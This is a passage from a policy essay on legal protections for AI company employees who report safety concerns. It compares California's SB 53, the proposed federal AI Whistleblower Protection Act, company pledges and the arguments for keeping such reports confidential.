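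The fine for retaliation may not deter a large company much, since LawAI puts it at no more than $10,000 per violation, or 0.002 percent of $500 million. A successful lawsuit could cost the company far more, because the employee could recover damages and legal fees. Even so, Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, called the secure internal channel and the duty to inform staff of their rights a step forward.

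### The federal bill

No federal law specifically protects AI company employees who report safety risks. Senator Chuck Grassley and five colleagues from both parties introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* on 15 May 2025, and the Senate sent it to its health, education and labour committee. Legisletter's tracking page for the bill, *S. 1792*, showed no further action more than a year later. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* reports that 22 outside groups wrote to the committee's chairman in favour of the bill.

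In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, thought this gave the protections their best chance of a vote, because Congress always has to pass a defence bill. Cooper and Burke (2026), in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization Act*, reported that by mid-October the full House had passed the bill, but in the Senate only the Armed Services Committee had. It is unclear whether the final version will include the amendment. If the whistleblower bill does not pass in some form before this Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

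The bill would protect current and former employees and independent contractors who report to a supervisor, a regulator, the attorney general or any member of Congress. They could report a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. The bill sets no minimum number of deaths, so it would cover many concerns that SB 53 does not. An employee who suffered retaliation could get her job back and double her lost pay.

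Like SB 53, it does not address going public. In *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) propose adding a conditional disclosure rule. It would protect an employee who goes public after a report has not led to adequate action within "a reasonable period". It would also protect her if she reasonably believed that the danger was serious and imminent, or that reporting would be futile or lead to retaliation or the concealment of evidence. The rule would not cover classified information.

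| Text | Legal force | Routes to try first | Time limit | When staff can go public at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *A Right to Warn*, fourth principle | None, a request to companies | Anonymous process reaching the board, regulators and an independent body | None stated | If no adequate process exists |
| EU directive, Article 15 | Binding | Public authority, with or without the employer | Usually 3 months for each report, up to 6 for an authority | Imminent danger, retaliation or little prospect of action |
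| Proposed addition to the US bill | None yet | The employer or an outside authority | "Reasonable period" | Imminent danger, futility, retaliation or concealment |

Gitau and colleagues also object to a phrase already in the bill, which protects a report of a danger only if the company has failed "to appropriately respond" to that danger. An employee would therefore have to prove both that the danger existed and that the company's response was inadequate. The company could defend itself by pointing to almost any response, however superficial. If the sceptics are right that dissent channels mainly produce polite replies, this wording would give companies a legal reason to send more of them.

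### What OpenAI and Anthropic have promised

OpenAI and Anthropic have both published commitments on staff who take concerns outside the company. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy*, made public after the 2024 dispute over its exit agreements, allows employees to report possible lawbreaking to government agencies. In the October 2024 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, its rules for managing dangerous capabilities, Anthropic promised not to use non-disparagement agreements in ways that could discourage people from publicly raising safety concerns. It also promised staff an anonymous way to report breaches of the policy.

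Anthropic's promise covers criticism but not the release of confidential evidence. A former employee could say publicly that she thought a safeguard was inadequate, but she would still have to keep the test results confidential. If she could not show them, the company could dismiss her statement as an opinion, and outsiders could not easily tell who was right. The fourth principle of the 2024 letter would protect her if she published the relevant results after other processes had failed. A right to report lawbreaking to the government is also narrower than that principle, since a dangerous product may be legal.

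### Where the comparison with government fails

Diplomats' experience is only a rough guide to how publicity would work at AI companies. A leaked dissent message usually contains opinions and some diplomatic information, but a full account of a safety flaw in an AI model might include instructions for exploiting it, or a training method that a competitor or foreign government could copy. An AI company therefore has a stronger reason to restrict the content of a report, and a responsible employee has more reason to hesitate before leaking it.

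Employees also have much more money at stake. Using self-reported pay, Gitau and colleagues put median pay for an Anthropic engineer at about $557,000 a year, with 44 to 57 percent of it in equity. That is roughly $245,000 to $317,000 a year in equity, which employees can often sell only at certain times. Daniel Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million in equity when he refused to sign OpenAI's exit agreement, according to Sayidali and colleagues. The law is unsettled on how far a dismissed employee could recover unvested shares.

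Equity can discourage disclosure even if the company never retaliates. If a damaging story lowers the company's value, the employee who disclosed the problem loses money along with every other shareholder. A diplomat who embarrasses the Secretary of State does not lose savings as a result. But an employee who has already sold a large block of shares may be able to take a risk that a diplomat with a mortgage cannot. Foreign employees whose visas depend on their employer have more to lose, because losing their job may mean leaving the country.

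Congress routinely oversees the State Department, and a House committee read the Kabul dissent message after issuing a subpoena. A legislature can investigate an AI company too, but no committee regularly reviews the company's internal disagreements. *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* argued in 2024 that companies had only weak duties to share safety information with governments, and none to share it with civil society. SB 53 has since added some duties, but LawAI notes that the state office receiving incident reports has no clear power to make a company change its behaviour.

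Lawmakers can also be kept from knowing what the executive branch knows. Tucker (2026) reports in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms on secret safety measures* that in August 2026 the White House was keeping its safety work with AI firms secret, while lawmakers criticised its "ad-hoc" strategy. Public disclosure matters more when official oversight is weak, because customers, investors and voters may be the only outsiders who can pressure a company. Weak oversight also leaves employees with fewer safe places to take information that they should not publish.

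But leading AI researchers are scarce, so managers who fear losing them have a reason to listen even when a concern stays completely secret. This helps the engineer in the example less, unless more senior colleagues agree with her and are willing to leave.

### The case for secrecy

Companies can make a serious case for keeping reports confidential. California's legislature accepted part of it when it exempted employee reports from the public-records law, finding that the reports might contain information that "could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident". A company needs time to repair a weak safeguard before would-be attackers learn about it. It can also reasonably object that an employee may not have seen the test that disproves her concern, and that publishing an unfounded accusation is unfair to the colleagues she names. The EU directive protects the identity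 of accused people while an investigation continues.

Companies can also argue that publicity damages honest discussion, as it seems to have done at the Federal Reserve and, by Jacob Coxon's account, at OpenAI. If every rejected concern could appear in a newspaper three months later, managers might write their answers for lawyers and journalists instead of the person who raised the concern, and engineers might stop putting doubts in writing.

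Most of these arguments support secrecy about names, technical details or unfinished investigations. They are not reasons to permanently hide how many serious concerns a company received, how many its investigators upheld and how many it then ignored. Publishing those figures should do little harm to candour, because they don't reveal what anyone wrote. Conditional disclosure can reveal that, so candour is a better argument against it. But an employee with no legal way to go public may leak the document anyway, possibly to someone who won't remove the dangerous parts.

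Companies disagree about regulation. A California Assembly analysis listed Anthropic among SB 53's supporters, while two industry groups, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, opposed it. All three took positions on the bill as a whole, so the two groups may not have objected to its rules on reporting.

The hardest cases are those where even a careful public description would reveal too much. If the engineer's company ignored her, publishing the steps that defeat the safeguard could cause the harm she wanted to prevent. Saunders thinks staff should be able to get a concern addressed without having to trust the company to handle it alone. For such a flaw, that would require a regulator or independent body with the expertise to test the safeguard and the security to protect the details. If that body confirmed the flaw and the company still did nothing, it could announce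 that the company had left a serious safety problem unresolved, without explaining how to exploit it.
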